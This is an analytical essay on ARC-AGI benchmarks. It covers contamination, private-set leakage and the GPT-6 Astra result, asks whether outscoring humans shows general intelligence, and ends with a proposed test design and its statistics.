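These scores fell just short of the human range, but they were far higher than we would expect from a program without common sense if the questions required it. The 2019 model could not even hold a conversation. Levesque was probably right that people answer such questions by thinking about councils and protesters. But he was wrong to assume that a machine would have to do the same, because ordinary text contains enough traces of people's common sense to point to the right answer. A model that has absorbed those traces has arguably acquired some common sense, but the test could not measure how much.

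### Searching through combinations

ARC has no text to exploit, and each puzzle has its own rule. In the first ARC competition, which drew 913 teams in 2020, the winner nevertheless solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force program search. The method works as follows:

1. Programmers write a library of small operations, such as rotating a grid, recolouring an object or keeping only the largest shape.
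2. The software joins these operations into chains and runs each chain on the puzzle's example inputs.
3. It discards every chain that gets even one cell of an example output wrong.
4. It applies a surviving chain to the test input and submits the result.

A library of 100 operations allows 10,000 chains of two steps, a million of three and ten billion of five. Search therefore handles short rules well but runs out of time on long ones. The method dominated for three years, but the best competition score had reached only 30% by 2023. According to Vahdati and colleagues, most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps, which helps explain why search scored as high as it did. ARC-AGI-2 has longer rules partly for this reason.

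As with Deep Blue, most of the intelligence belongs to the programmers, who chose the operations after studying the public puzzles. The software could not solve a puzzle that needed an operation they left out.

### A small model trained only on ARC

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a much more successful narrow system, a neural network with 75 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest LLaMa 3.1 model has about 5,400 times as many. The network's vocabulary has only 14 symbols, ten for colours and four for the layout of the grids. Its developers trained it only on ARC data.

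The network received the coordinates of every cell in the grid, because reading the cells as one long string would obscure which ones were neighbours. Its training set included rotated, reflected, recoloured and enlarged copies of the puzzles. Training it to predict four symbols ahead instead of one raised its score from about 70% to 76%.

To solve a puzzle, the system answers several transformed versions of it and reverses the transformations on its answers. It then discards any answer that breaks a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the input and output. Finally, it ranks the remaining answers by the probability the network assigns them across the versions, and submits the top two. Training the network and answering the whole public evaluation set took a little over four hours on a single graphics processor.

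The network scored about 76%, while crowd workers averaged 64% on the same public evaluation tasks. It can't read a word or play a game, yet it outscored the average participant on a test designed to favour people. However, the developers could study these puzzles, and the training data included each puzzle's worked examples, though not the test answers. The network might do worse on private puzzles. Even so, anyone who took an ARC-AGI-1 score alone as proof of general ability would have to conclude that this network has more of it than the average crowd worker.

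On ARC-AGI-2 the network scored about 17%, and eight such networks combined scored 22%. Individual people average between 53% and 60%, so the harder puzzles restored most of people's advantage. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, won the top paper award in the foundation's 2025 competition. It shows a similar drop, from 45% on ARC-AGI-1 to 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

A narrow system can solve puzzles without having practised on similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* describes CompressARC, which starts with a new, untrained network of 76,000 parameters for every puzzle. Each network learns from its one puzzle for about 20 minutes, and the system solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Leaked tasks can't have helped, since each network has seen only one puzzle. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC acquires a skill from very little experience, but its designers built it for coloured grids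 and it can't do anything else.

Vahdati and colleagues report that the best large model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, at $7.17 and $13.62 per puzzle. This doesn't fit their finding that scores fall by a factor of two to three between the tests for every kind of method, from which they infer that all methods share a basic weakness in combining rules. Large models mostly avoided so large a drop by early 2026, either because they reason better or because their training had prepared them for both tests.

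### Training on lookalikes

*ARC-AGI-3* sets out how a developer could prepare a large model for ARC without ever seeing a private puzzle:

1. The developer asks a model to invent more puzzles like the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the solutions. This is easy with ARC, because answers are simply right or wrong.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeats the process with the improved model.

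The loop can produce millions of puzzles. Suppose again that rules are chains of operations from a library of 100. If the developer generates three million random puzzles with three-step rules, any particular rule has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A puzzle that nobody outside the foundation has seen would then probably use a rule the model had already practised. With five-step rules, the same three million puzzles would cover at most 0.03% of the possibilities. Models also benefit from practising similar rules, so the real difference is less extreme, but longer rules are still harder to cover.

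Keeping the test puzzles secret does little to prevent this when they are built the same way as the public ones. The foundation believes this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it.

Competition teams do something similar openly. The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on synthetic puzzles and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Vahdati and colleagues say the winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. The Nvidia team also used test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's own examples before answering. A 2024 entry had reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with this technique. Test-time training is harder to dismiss as preparation because the system learns after it receives the puzzle, much as a person studies the examples before trying the test grid.

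### What the colour code proves

The foundation's main published evidence of exposure is a line that ARC Prize (2025) found in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning while testing the model. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini nevertheless wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses these colours for 3 and 6.

The model is unlikely to have got both colours right by luck, because matching ten colours to ten digits at random would do that only about once in 90 tries. It also didn't use the usual numbering of colours on computer terminals, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. It had evidently learned ARC's colour code in training and recognised the format.

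A model trained on a large part of the internet would be likely to pick up the colour code, because hundreds of ARC puzzles have been online since 2019, along with programs and articles that explain it. So the line does not show that Google trained Gemini on generated puzzles, and it is no evidence that the model had seen private ones. ARC Prize concedes that it can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

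Testers could better judge whether a model had trained on similar puzzles by shuffling the digits that stand for colours, or replacing them with letters, and measuring how far its score fell. Swapping green and magenta would hardly affect people. But even a steady score would not rule out such training, because developers who recolour their practice puzzles, as Cognizant's did, teach a model not to rely on particular digits.

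### Whether o3 just tried everything

OpenAI's o3 was the first system to reach a high score on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024 it got 75.7% on the semi-private set for about $2,000 of computing, and 87.5% for an estimated $346,000. Pfister and Jud argue that the result was due to knowledge and massive trial and error, not intelligence.

Pfister and Jud argue that every rule in ARC's puzzles combines operations from a small, known set, so a solver never has to work out how to frame the problem. Someone planning a journey, by contrast, must first decide whether cost, time or comfort matters. An ARC solver can also test any number of rules on the worked examples before it submits an answer. Few problems in ordinary life allow this. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try out a hundred ways of taking a bend. They conclude that a method that depends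 on trials without consequences can't be the basis for AGI, however well it does on ARC.

They rely partly on Chollet's view that o3 cost so much because it had to explore an enormous number of possible solutions. But Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, so they disagree with him more about the value of o3's method than about how it worked. OpenAI had not published enough detail for outsiders to settle either question.

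The costs give some support to Chollet's side. The expensive run cost about 172 times as much as the cheap one and scored just under 12 points higher, so the extra search explains only the last part of the score. But even the cheap run cost $20 per puzzle, which pays for many attempts. Later models did better for much less money. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle, and Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

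*ARC Prize 2025* also mentions a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, less than a short paragraph, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on it. Gemini 3 Pro can't have written out and tested thousands of combinations in 96 tokens. Its short solution is evidence against trial and error, but it is also what we would expect if the model had practised on thousands of similar puzzles, so critics of the scores need to choose carefully between these two explanations.

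The point about free trials is stronger, and ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses it by counting every action. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and at maximum effort, used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline, which it could not have done by pressing keys at random. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they could finish the games. It says this is still true of brute-force methods, but leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. The games are still more forgiving than a coffee machine, because a player who makes mistakes can restart the level.

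### How long each version lasted

The foundation set the grand prize threshold at 85% in its competitions on the first two tests, so that score is a convenient point of comparison.

| Test | Released | Best scores over time | Time until a system scored about 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20% (2020), 30% (2023), 53.5% (2024 competition), 87.5% (December 2024), 96% (early 2026) | 5 years |
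| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition), 54% (late 2025), 84.6% (early 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026), 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | Under 6 months with the adapter |

The scores come from different sets of tasks, and the systems had very different budgets. Competition entries had to run within strict computing limits, which did not apply to o3 or later commercial models. On ARC-AGI-3, no system in the table has reached 85% with the Standard harness.

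AI systems beat each version faster than the last, surely in part because they were much more capable when the later tests came out. Developers also had more reason to prepare. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models, so a good result had become useful publicity. The dates can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Keeping the tasks secret

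A private set prevents a system from memorising the answers, but developers can still learn about the set from their scores. Pfister and Jud point out that some competitors ran their programs on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles several hundred times. Suppose a team submits 300 versions of a program, each with an even chance of solving any of 100 puzzles. If the results are independent, the luckiest version will probably score about 64%, even though it is no better than the others. Versions of one program tend to solve the same puzzles, so the gain from luck would be smaller in practice. In 2025 the foundation used one secret set for the running leaderboard and another for the final result, which removes most of this advantage.

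Training on lookalikes of the public tasks requires a different defence. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private, and the foundation deliberately gave the private games many mechanics that the public ones lack. Training on a million variations of the public games would therefore miss much of what the private games require.

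All the games still share a format, so a developer could train a model on thousands of invented games that fit it. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting. It tries to exclude the practice by ranking only general-purpose models that developers haven't specially prepared for the games, but outsiders can't directly check how a company trained its model.

The Decoder raised the possibility that Anthropic had prepared Claude Opus 5 for the format of ARC-AGI-3, on which the model made a large gain in July 2026. Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and did not explain the improvement. The company could have paid people to label good moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar puzzles, then rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself. The Decoder stresses that none of this shows training on the actual games. On Witness, a private collection of interactive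 puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, which was not significantly different from the scores of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. A gain that shrinks on a related test is a reason to suspect preparation, but it could also shrink because the tests differ in difficulty or in the skills they need.

Official testing risks exposing the foundation's semi-private games, because the foundation has to send them to the computers of the company whose model it is testing. This led to a dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with a new rule about customers' data. According to The Decoder, Anthropic would keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days for safety checks, and for up to two years if the checks flagged a violation. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that it offered to publish results if it could test the model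 without handing over the questions.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned to train on the prompts it stored for safety checks. The foundation's caution was still sensible, because it can't take a game back once a copy is on someone else's computers, and replacing 55 games would mean inventing new ones and testing them on people. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system meant to give customers the same privacy as if it kept none of their data. That should remove the obstacle if the foundation accepts the assurance.

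ARC Prize also watches for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Under its testing policy, a gap that narrows over time is a possible sign that the semi-private set has been exposed. This check stops working near the top of the scale, because a model that scores 99.9% on the semi-private games leaves almost no room for a gap, whether or not it has seen them. ARC Prize has recruited an academic panel, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Todd Gureckis, to oversee its handling of the hidden tasks. The panel can audit the foundation's procedures, but the foundation still has to rely on contracts and trust for what happens inside AI companies.

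The fully private games are much safer, since only a few trusted partners receive them. But the foundation reserves them for its competition, so they can't be used to check the scores of commercial models such as Astra.

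## What outscoring humans does and does not establish

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which it got with its memory features switched on, could support claims of very different strength:

1. Astra plays these games better than the people who tried them.
2. It would do as well on new games of the same kind.
3. It learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do.
4. It has general intelligence.
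5. It can do most human work.

The score alone is strong evidence for the claims at the top of the list but very weak evidence for those at the bottom. General intelligence and the ability to do most human work are also less closely tied than they seem. A machine without general intelligence might do most office jobs because its developers had prepared it for each one, while a machine that could learn anything it encountered might be unable to do many physical jobs because it had no hands.

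### From these games to new ones

There is good evidence that Astra plays the 55 semi-private games better than the median participant. It used fewer actions on 96% of levels. ARC Prize ran each configuration only once, but all four adapter runs at medium effort or above scored over 98%, which is nearly as strong evidence as repeated runs of one configuration. This evidence applies to Astra when it keeps its memory between moves. When it had only its own notes, it fell short of the baseline.

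Whether Astra would do as well on new games depends on how well the 55 private games represent them. If the private games are about as long as the public ones, Astra must have completed all 55, because failing just the last level of one ten-level game would have lowered its score by a third of a point, to below 99.7%. A machine that finished only 94% of such games would complete 55 in a row about 3% of the time, so Astra's true rate is probably higher than 94%.

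The estimate covers games that the same studio makes to the same rules. A harder check would use games that somebody else designed after Astra came out. The closest so far is DiG-bench, where Astra at maximum effort won nearly all the games even with a basic harness, but those games were public, which weakens the result.

Secret practice on thousands of similar games would not undermine either of these claims, but it would undermine the claim that Astra learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people, because the games would have been familiar.

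### Learning unfamiliar tasks

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* divides the skills its games require into exploration, modelling (understanding a game well enough to predict how it behaves), goal-setting and planning. Learning almost anything takes some of each. But ARC Prize concedes that its environments are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike much of the real world.

Determinism makes learning much easier. If pressing a key always has the same effect in the same situation, one press is enough to learn what it does there. But if one lever pays out 60% of the time and another 50%, telling them apart reliably takes about 400 pulls of each. Most skills outside games, such as working out which food upsets a baby, involve some noise of this kind. People are not very good at learning from noisy results, so a machine might do better there than on the grids, but an ARC-AGI-3 score can't be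 used to predict whether it would.

Evidence for the full claim would have to include tasks that involve chance, other people, and lessons the learner must still remember the following week. Epoch AI's board-game experiment tested the last of these and found little sign of learning, but it predates Astra. The present evidence supports a narrower claim, which leaves out everything Astra read in training, that with its memory intact it learns deterministic games of this type in about as many actions as a competent person, or fewer.

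### Construct and predictive validity

Psychologists use "construct validity" to mean how well a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. They use "predictive validity" to mean how well its scores predict something outside the test, such as job performance.

A score can predict an ability without measuring it. Among primary-school children, shoe size predicts vocabulary quite well, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. But giving a child bigger shoes would not teach the child any words, and shoe size stops predicting vocabulary among adults. A puzzle score can fail in both ways when testers move from people to machines, because developers can raise it directly and whatever tied it to other abilities in people may be missing in machines.

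The claim about general intelligence depends mainly on construct validity, while the claim about work depends mainly on predictive validity. ARC Prize has asserted some of both, writing in its analysis of earlier models that the environments "isolate abstract reasoning" and that they make "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". Researchers could test these hypotheses by checking whether models that do better on the games also do better elsewhere.

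There is a little evidence on this. Dhar and colleagues found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not always rank higher with users. Another rough comparison is possible using the tables on OpenAI's launch page for Astra, which include three models with official ARC-AGI-3 scores. The comparison below uses Astra's score with the Standard harness.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
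|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% | 30.2% | 7.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 70.2% | 65.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9% | 52.6% | 37.3% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 41.4% | 26.9% | 18.1% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 97.6% | 73.2% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96.0% | 93.7% | 94.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
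| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | 90.4% | 92.5% |

The models rank in the same order on the three tests of computer use, coding and professional tasks as on ARC-AGI-3. Sol overtakes Opus 5 on mathematics and science questions, and Opus 5 leads on the general index. This is roughly what one would expect if ARC-AGI-3 measured skill at acting in an environment rather than knowledge.

This is weak evidence, though. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, OpenAI chose which tests to publish, and Constantin reports that the company revised five of its figures after the launch. Even the order on ARC-AGI-3 is uncertain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% when it kept its reasoning between moves. That score comes from the public games, but a similar result on the private ones would put Sol ahead of Opus 5, and the order would no longer match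 the one on computer use.

A further difficulty, shown in the last row, is that a test can no longer predict which models will do better at something else once they all score above 90%. The three models are within five points of one another on ARC-AGI-2 but 55 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 will soon have the same problem as ARC-AGI-2 if other models catch up with Astra, so anyone who wants to study its predictive validity should probably use the scores from 2026.

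### Useful models that failed the games

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games that begin with a tutorial level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives its score at launch as 0.25%, and the score rose to 0.5% after the April revision. Yet METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, put the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). This means Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person a day and a half of work.

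METR's estimates for tasks this long are uncertain, but the contrast would hold even if the true figure were half as large. An employer who had chosen a programming assistant by its scores on grid games would have rejected a very useful one.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern in July, scoring 83% on very hard mathematics and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 score reflects efficiency as well as completion, so 7.8% is not the share of games the model solved. People finished the public games in only 42% of plays. Alberto therefore gets both figures wrong in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which calls the score scandalous because people "reliably score >90%" and the model solves fewer than one game in ten. Part of the gap also came from the harness, and the same may be true of Opus 4.6, which did far better on one game with the Duke harness.

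Neuropsychologists are careful about inferring two separate abilities from a patient who can understand speech but not produce it. Speaking may be the harder task, and the injury may have damaged a single ability that both require. They become confident that there are two abilities when they also find a patient who speaks fluently but understands little. Opus 4.6 and Sol are like the first patient, because their results are compatible with a single scale of machine ability on which grid games are harder than programming.

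A machine might match people on the games and be useless for nearly everything else. ARC-AGI-1 already has an example in Cognizant's small network, which can only do grid puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, the equivalent would be a small program, trained only on invented grid games, that finished the private games about as efficiently as people. StochasticGoose, which won the preview competition, was a very early attempt at something like this. If somebody succeeds, parity on ARC-AGI-3 will become much weaker evidence of general ability, for Astra as well as for later models, because a narrow system will have achieved it too.

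Astra is plainly not that machine, but its lead on the games does not extend to every test. By OpenAI's own figures, it trails Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index (61.2 to 65.7) and Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%). Opus 5 also beats it on both, although Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness is less than half of Astra's.

### General intelligence and most human work

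To support the claim of general intelligence, somebody would have to test Astra on a broad range of abilities and compare it with people on each. Hendrycks and colleagues set out one way to test such a range, but their paper profiles GPT-4 and GPT-5, not Astra. Their method also lacks a comparison with people, which Google DeepMind's plan would supply once the missing tests exist.

For the claim about work, OpenAI's charter provides a written standard. It defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also has a test called GDPval, which consists of professional tasks from dozens of occupations. EconoTimes (2026), a business news site, points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, which leaves open whether Astra meets OpenAI's own standard. The 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI gives no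 human score for comparison and because a great deal of valuable work is physical, such as lifting patients and mending roofs.

Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. So under OpenAI's definition, a machine that succeeds at a job may help to remove it from the jobs that count. In the 1930s, firms paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic. Machines took over the work, its price collapsed, and nobody now counts long division among the things that make human labour valuable.

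### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI's claim was less definite than the headlines. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. On the launch page, OpenAI says Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but allowed that it was "sort of" here. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, simply posted that AGI had arrived.

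Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). He also called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, in a post that gleem quotes on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*. His underlying objection is older than Astra. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain that such announcements confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

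This seems right as a reply to Huang, whose three words were not an argument, but it is incomplete as a reply to the ARC result. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to measure a kind of flexibility, so a critic should say either how Astra gamed it or which other kind of flexibility is missing. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales gave the second kind of reply, telling Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but that many other things are missing. He also predicted that people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and promised to eat his hat if nobody did.

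ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" and said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

### Whether the standard moved

ARC Prize acknowledged the limits of its tests before Astra scored 99.9%. Pfister and Jud quote François Chollet as saying in 2024, after o3's success on the first test, that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI". The foundation's March 2026 paper described the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that would require new versions. TBPN Digest (2026), a broadcast summary and therefore a weaker source, reports that the foundation was already working on a fourth version that month. In July, Chollet also accepted that companies could use general-purpose memory settings, two months before Astra reached its score with them.

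ARC Prize's publicity was less careful than its paper. In April it published its human results with the words, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It opened the post by saying that AGI is here when a system can learn like a human, and explained that a score of 100% would mean an AI had matched the median human's efficiency on every level. Semafor wrote that the test would warn when true AGI arrived. A reader of these statements could reasonably have expected the September announcement to say that AGI had arrived.

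ARC Prize can defend its position as consistent. If matching people on the games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI, failure rules AGI out and success leaves the question open. But on that reasoning, the April result was weaker evidence against AGI than it sounded, because more than half of the human plays also ended without a full solution, and nobody concluded that those players lacked general intelligence. The result did show how far the models were behind the average participant. Astra's result removes that evidence, and ARC Prize should say so as plainly as it said the opposite in April.

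The formal standard therefore did not change, but it never defined an end point. TBPN Digest reports that the field can declare AGI when ARC runs out of gaps to test. People whose job is to look for gaps will keep finding them for a long time, and which gaps they find will matter more than whether any exist.

The next version could change the standard. ARC Prize says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger give open-ended innovation as the target of ARC-AGI-4 in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Everyone improvises a little, so a test of innovation might still suit ordinary people. But most people could not improve a language model. A test that required this would no longer favour them, and failing it would not show that a machine lacked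 something they have.

Critics complain that researchers have changed the standard for intelligence throughout the history of AI. Researchers once thought that chess required general intelligence, for example, but changed their minds after machines won. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing something similar, because Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition of AGI and now argues from a harder list of requirements attached to a bet. Whether Marcus changed his standard depends on when he set those requirements.

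It is reasonable to give a test less weight after an AI beats it if the test's makers stated its limits beforehand, or if the winning method turned out to be narrow. Chess meets the second condition because Deep Blue could only play chess. The Winograd schemas also meet it, because models that could not hold a conversation solved them. Nobody has yet shown that Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 was narrow. A critic may still say that the test was never sufficient for AGI, but would need new evidence to say that it was always a poor test of learning unfamiliar games.

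### Right answers and their causes

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that no benchmark could show that a system has general intelligence. General intelligence would produce right answers, but so would other things, so inferring it from right answers is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

He offers an alternative explanation for success on the ARC puzzles. People could generate every grid pattern that fits the constraints and label each with its transformation, so that a model only had to report what they had decided. Labelling every pattern is infeasible, because a 3 by 3 grid in ten colours has a billion patterns, which would take one person about 32 years at one second each, and ARC grids go up to 30 by 30. Restricting the patterns to sensible ones would help, but people would first have to identify them. A more practical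 version is to train a model on a large sample of invented puzzles, which worked well enough on ARC-AGI-1 to prove his point.

The argument is logically correct, but by the same standard a teacher could never conclude that a pupil understands fractions, and a doctor could never diagnose an illness. Both infer causes from results by asking which explanation makes the results most likely, and a tester can do the same. Roitblat would answer that we already know that a pupil has a human mind. This is a reason to require more evidence from machines, but we can still draw conclusions from that evidence.

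One of his examples suggests how to get it. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A program could try the arrangements one after another, or it could use the fact that every domino covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners were both the same colour. Either way the answer is no, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the method. On a ten-by-ten board, the number of ways to cover a full board with dominoes rises from about 13 million to about 259 billion, so a program that tries arrangements becomes far slower, while one that uses the colours answers as fast as before.

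Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3 partly serves the same purpose, because blind trial and error uses many of them. ARC Prize also saw Astra write down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invent a shorthand for tracking the state of play, which is some direct evidence that it was not just looking up an answer. This is not proof, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its moves, and OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Testers could change a rule halfway through a game to see whether the shorthand and the moves change with it.

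Another part of Roitblat's case holds up better. He argues that people do the hardest part of most problems before a machine starts, by deciding what the problem is. For example, nobody can give a machine a list of moves and a test for success when the question is whether Venice should build barriers against the sea or raise the city. ARC-AGI-3 hides its goals, but every game has a goal, a few controls and a definite winning condition, so a player who finds the goal has discovered a problem that a designer had already defined.

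### Finite tests and "any skill"

The objection that a finite test cannot certify an open-ended ability applies to every examination. We accept a driving test that covers a few miles of road because those roads resemble others. Similarly, results from fifty-five games support an estimate of performance on more games of the same kind, but not on tasks such as comforting a child or repairing a boiler. A thousand more such games would not help, because the missing evidence is about other kinds of task.

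ARC Prize's definition requires a system to be able to acquire "any skill a human can", so one trivial failure of the kind Walsh expects would refute the claim that a system meets it, and no number of successes would prove it. Read strictly, the definition also excludes every human, since nobody can learn every skill that some human can learn. A more usable definition would require a system to be able to learn nearly all of what an ordinary adult can learn. Confidence that a system met this definition could then grow as people tried different kinds of task and failed to find exceptions.

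### The argument that parity removes

Before Astra, there was a simple argument that language models lacked an important human ability. Ordinary people can experiment with an unfamiliar system and work out what it does and what it is for, while the models could hardly get past the first level.

That argument no longer works for Astra, at least when it can remember what it was doing. Anyone who thinks it still lacks the ability now has to show that its training covered games like these, or find another task that requires the same ability and that Astra fails. The result only slightly strengthens the case that Astra has everything people have. It removes one reason for doubt, but others remain, including doubts about lasting memory and about dealing with other people, noisy evidence and problems that nobody has set.

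## A specification for a test where parity would be meaningful

The test proposed below tries to turn the remaining doubts about lasting memory, other people and noisy evidence into tasks. Nobody has run it yet. Rules borrowed from existing work are credited to their source, and everything else, including how many tasks and people to use, is a suggestion.

### The claim and the tasks

Testers should first write down the claim they want to test. In this test, the claim is that a named system succeeds about as often as a typical adult, within the same number of actions, on unfamiliar tasks that ordinary adults can attempt without training. The claim does not cover physical work or how efficiently the developers trained the system. Each task is pass or fail, and the limit on actions is twice what the median successful player needed in a pilot study.

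The tasks come from five families that have little in common:

- **Hidden-rule games:** the player has to discover the rules and the goal, as in ARC-AGI-3.
- **Altered games:** the player gets a changed version of a well-known game. Chollet proposed this in 2019, with an arbiter who changes a game enough that the best strategy for the original stops working, and who keeps the new versions from developers.
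- **Unreliable devices:** the player has to run something like a simulated greenhouse, in which the right setting works only most of the time.
- **Joint tasks:** the player and a stranger each see half of a plan and have to complete it by exchanging typed messages.
- **Delayed lessons:** the player learns an invented procedure and has to carry it out a week later.

Problems that nobody has defined are missing, because a pass-or-fail score needs somebody to define success.

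Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, so he can use a score to estimate the underlying skill. For most benchmarks this is only a convenient assumption, since the makers use the questions they wrote. For this test, the testers would draw the tasks at random. They would collect more than they need, discard those that are broken or that hardly anyone in the pilot can solve, and draw 400 from each family by public lottery. Nobody would run an AI system on the candidate tasks first, so AI scores couldn't influence the choice. The lottery makes the result a fair estimate for the whole collection, although the collection still contains only tasks that its writers thought of.

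The pilot volunteers can't also supply the human baseline. Suppose half of all people could solve each candidate task, and the testers keep the tasks that at least six out of ten pilot volunteers solved. The volunteers' success rate on those tasks will be about 66%, but a new group's will be about 50%, because the volunteers' extra successes were luck. A machine as able as people would seem 16 points worse if the testers compared it with the pilot volunteers.

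### How many tasks it takes

The standard error of a score is the typical size of the gap between the score and the system's true success rate. For *n* independent pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 55 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 6.7 points and the interval is plus or minus 13. To narrow it to plus or minus 5, testers need about 385 tasks, because halving the interval takes four times as many. (ARC-AGI-3 also has 55 games in each private set, but its scores aren't pass or fail, and the error is much smaller for a machine that succeeds nearly every time.)

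Related tasks make a test less precise than it looks. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Someone who misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, and when Miller allowed for this, the standard error was about three times as large. Tasks by the same author can also be related, since authors reuse their favourite tricks. If a test has *n* tasks, with *m* from each author, and results on tasks by the same author correlate at *r*, it is as precise as a test with *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent tasks. With a correlation of 0.1, 400 tasks from ten authors are equivalent to only 82 independent tasks, while 400 from a hundred authors are equivalent to 308. Each family should therefore have about a hundred authors, none of whom works on another family. That is many more than in *ARC-AGI-3*, which credits fewer than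 twenty people with developing its environments.

Testers often neglect such corrections. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. An interval reported as plus or minus 5 points should then be plus or minus 8 to 12.5 points.

Both scores in a comparison with people contain error, but testers can reduce its effect on the difference by giving both sides the same tasks. An unusually hard batch then lowers both scores, and its effect largely cancels out when testers average the differences on each task. Suppose 80% of people can solve each task in the easier half of the test and 20% can solve each task in the harder half. Ten people attempt each task, and the machine attempts it once. If the machine and the people got different sets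 of 400 tasks, the difference between their scores would be uncertain by 5.8 points either way. If they get the same 400, and the machine has the same chances as people on three quarters of the tasks and the reverse on the rest (20% where people have 80%, and 80% where they have 20%), the uncertainty falls to 5.1 points.

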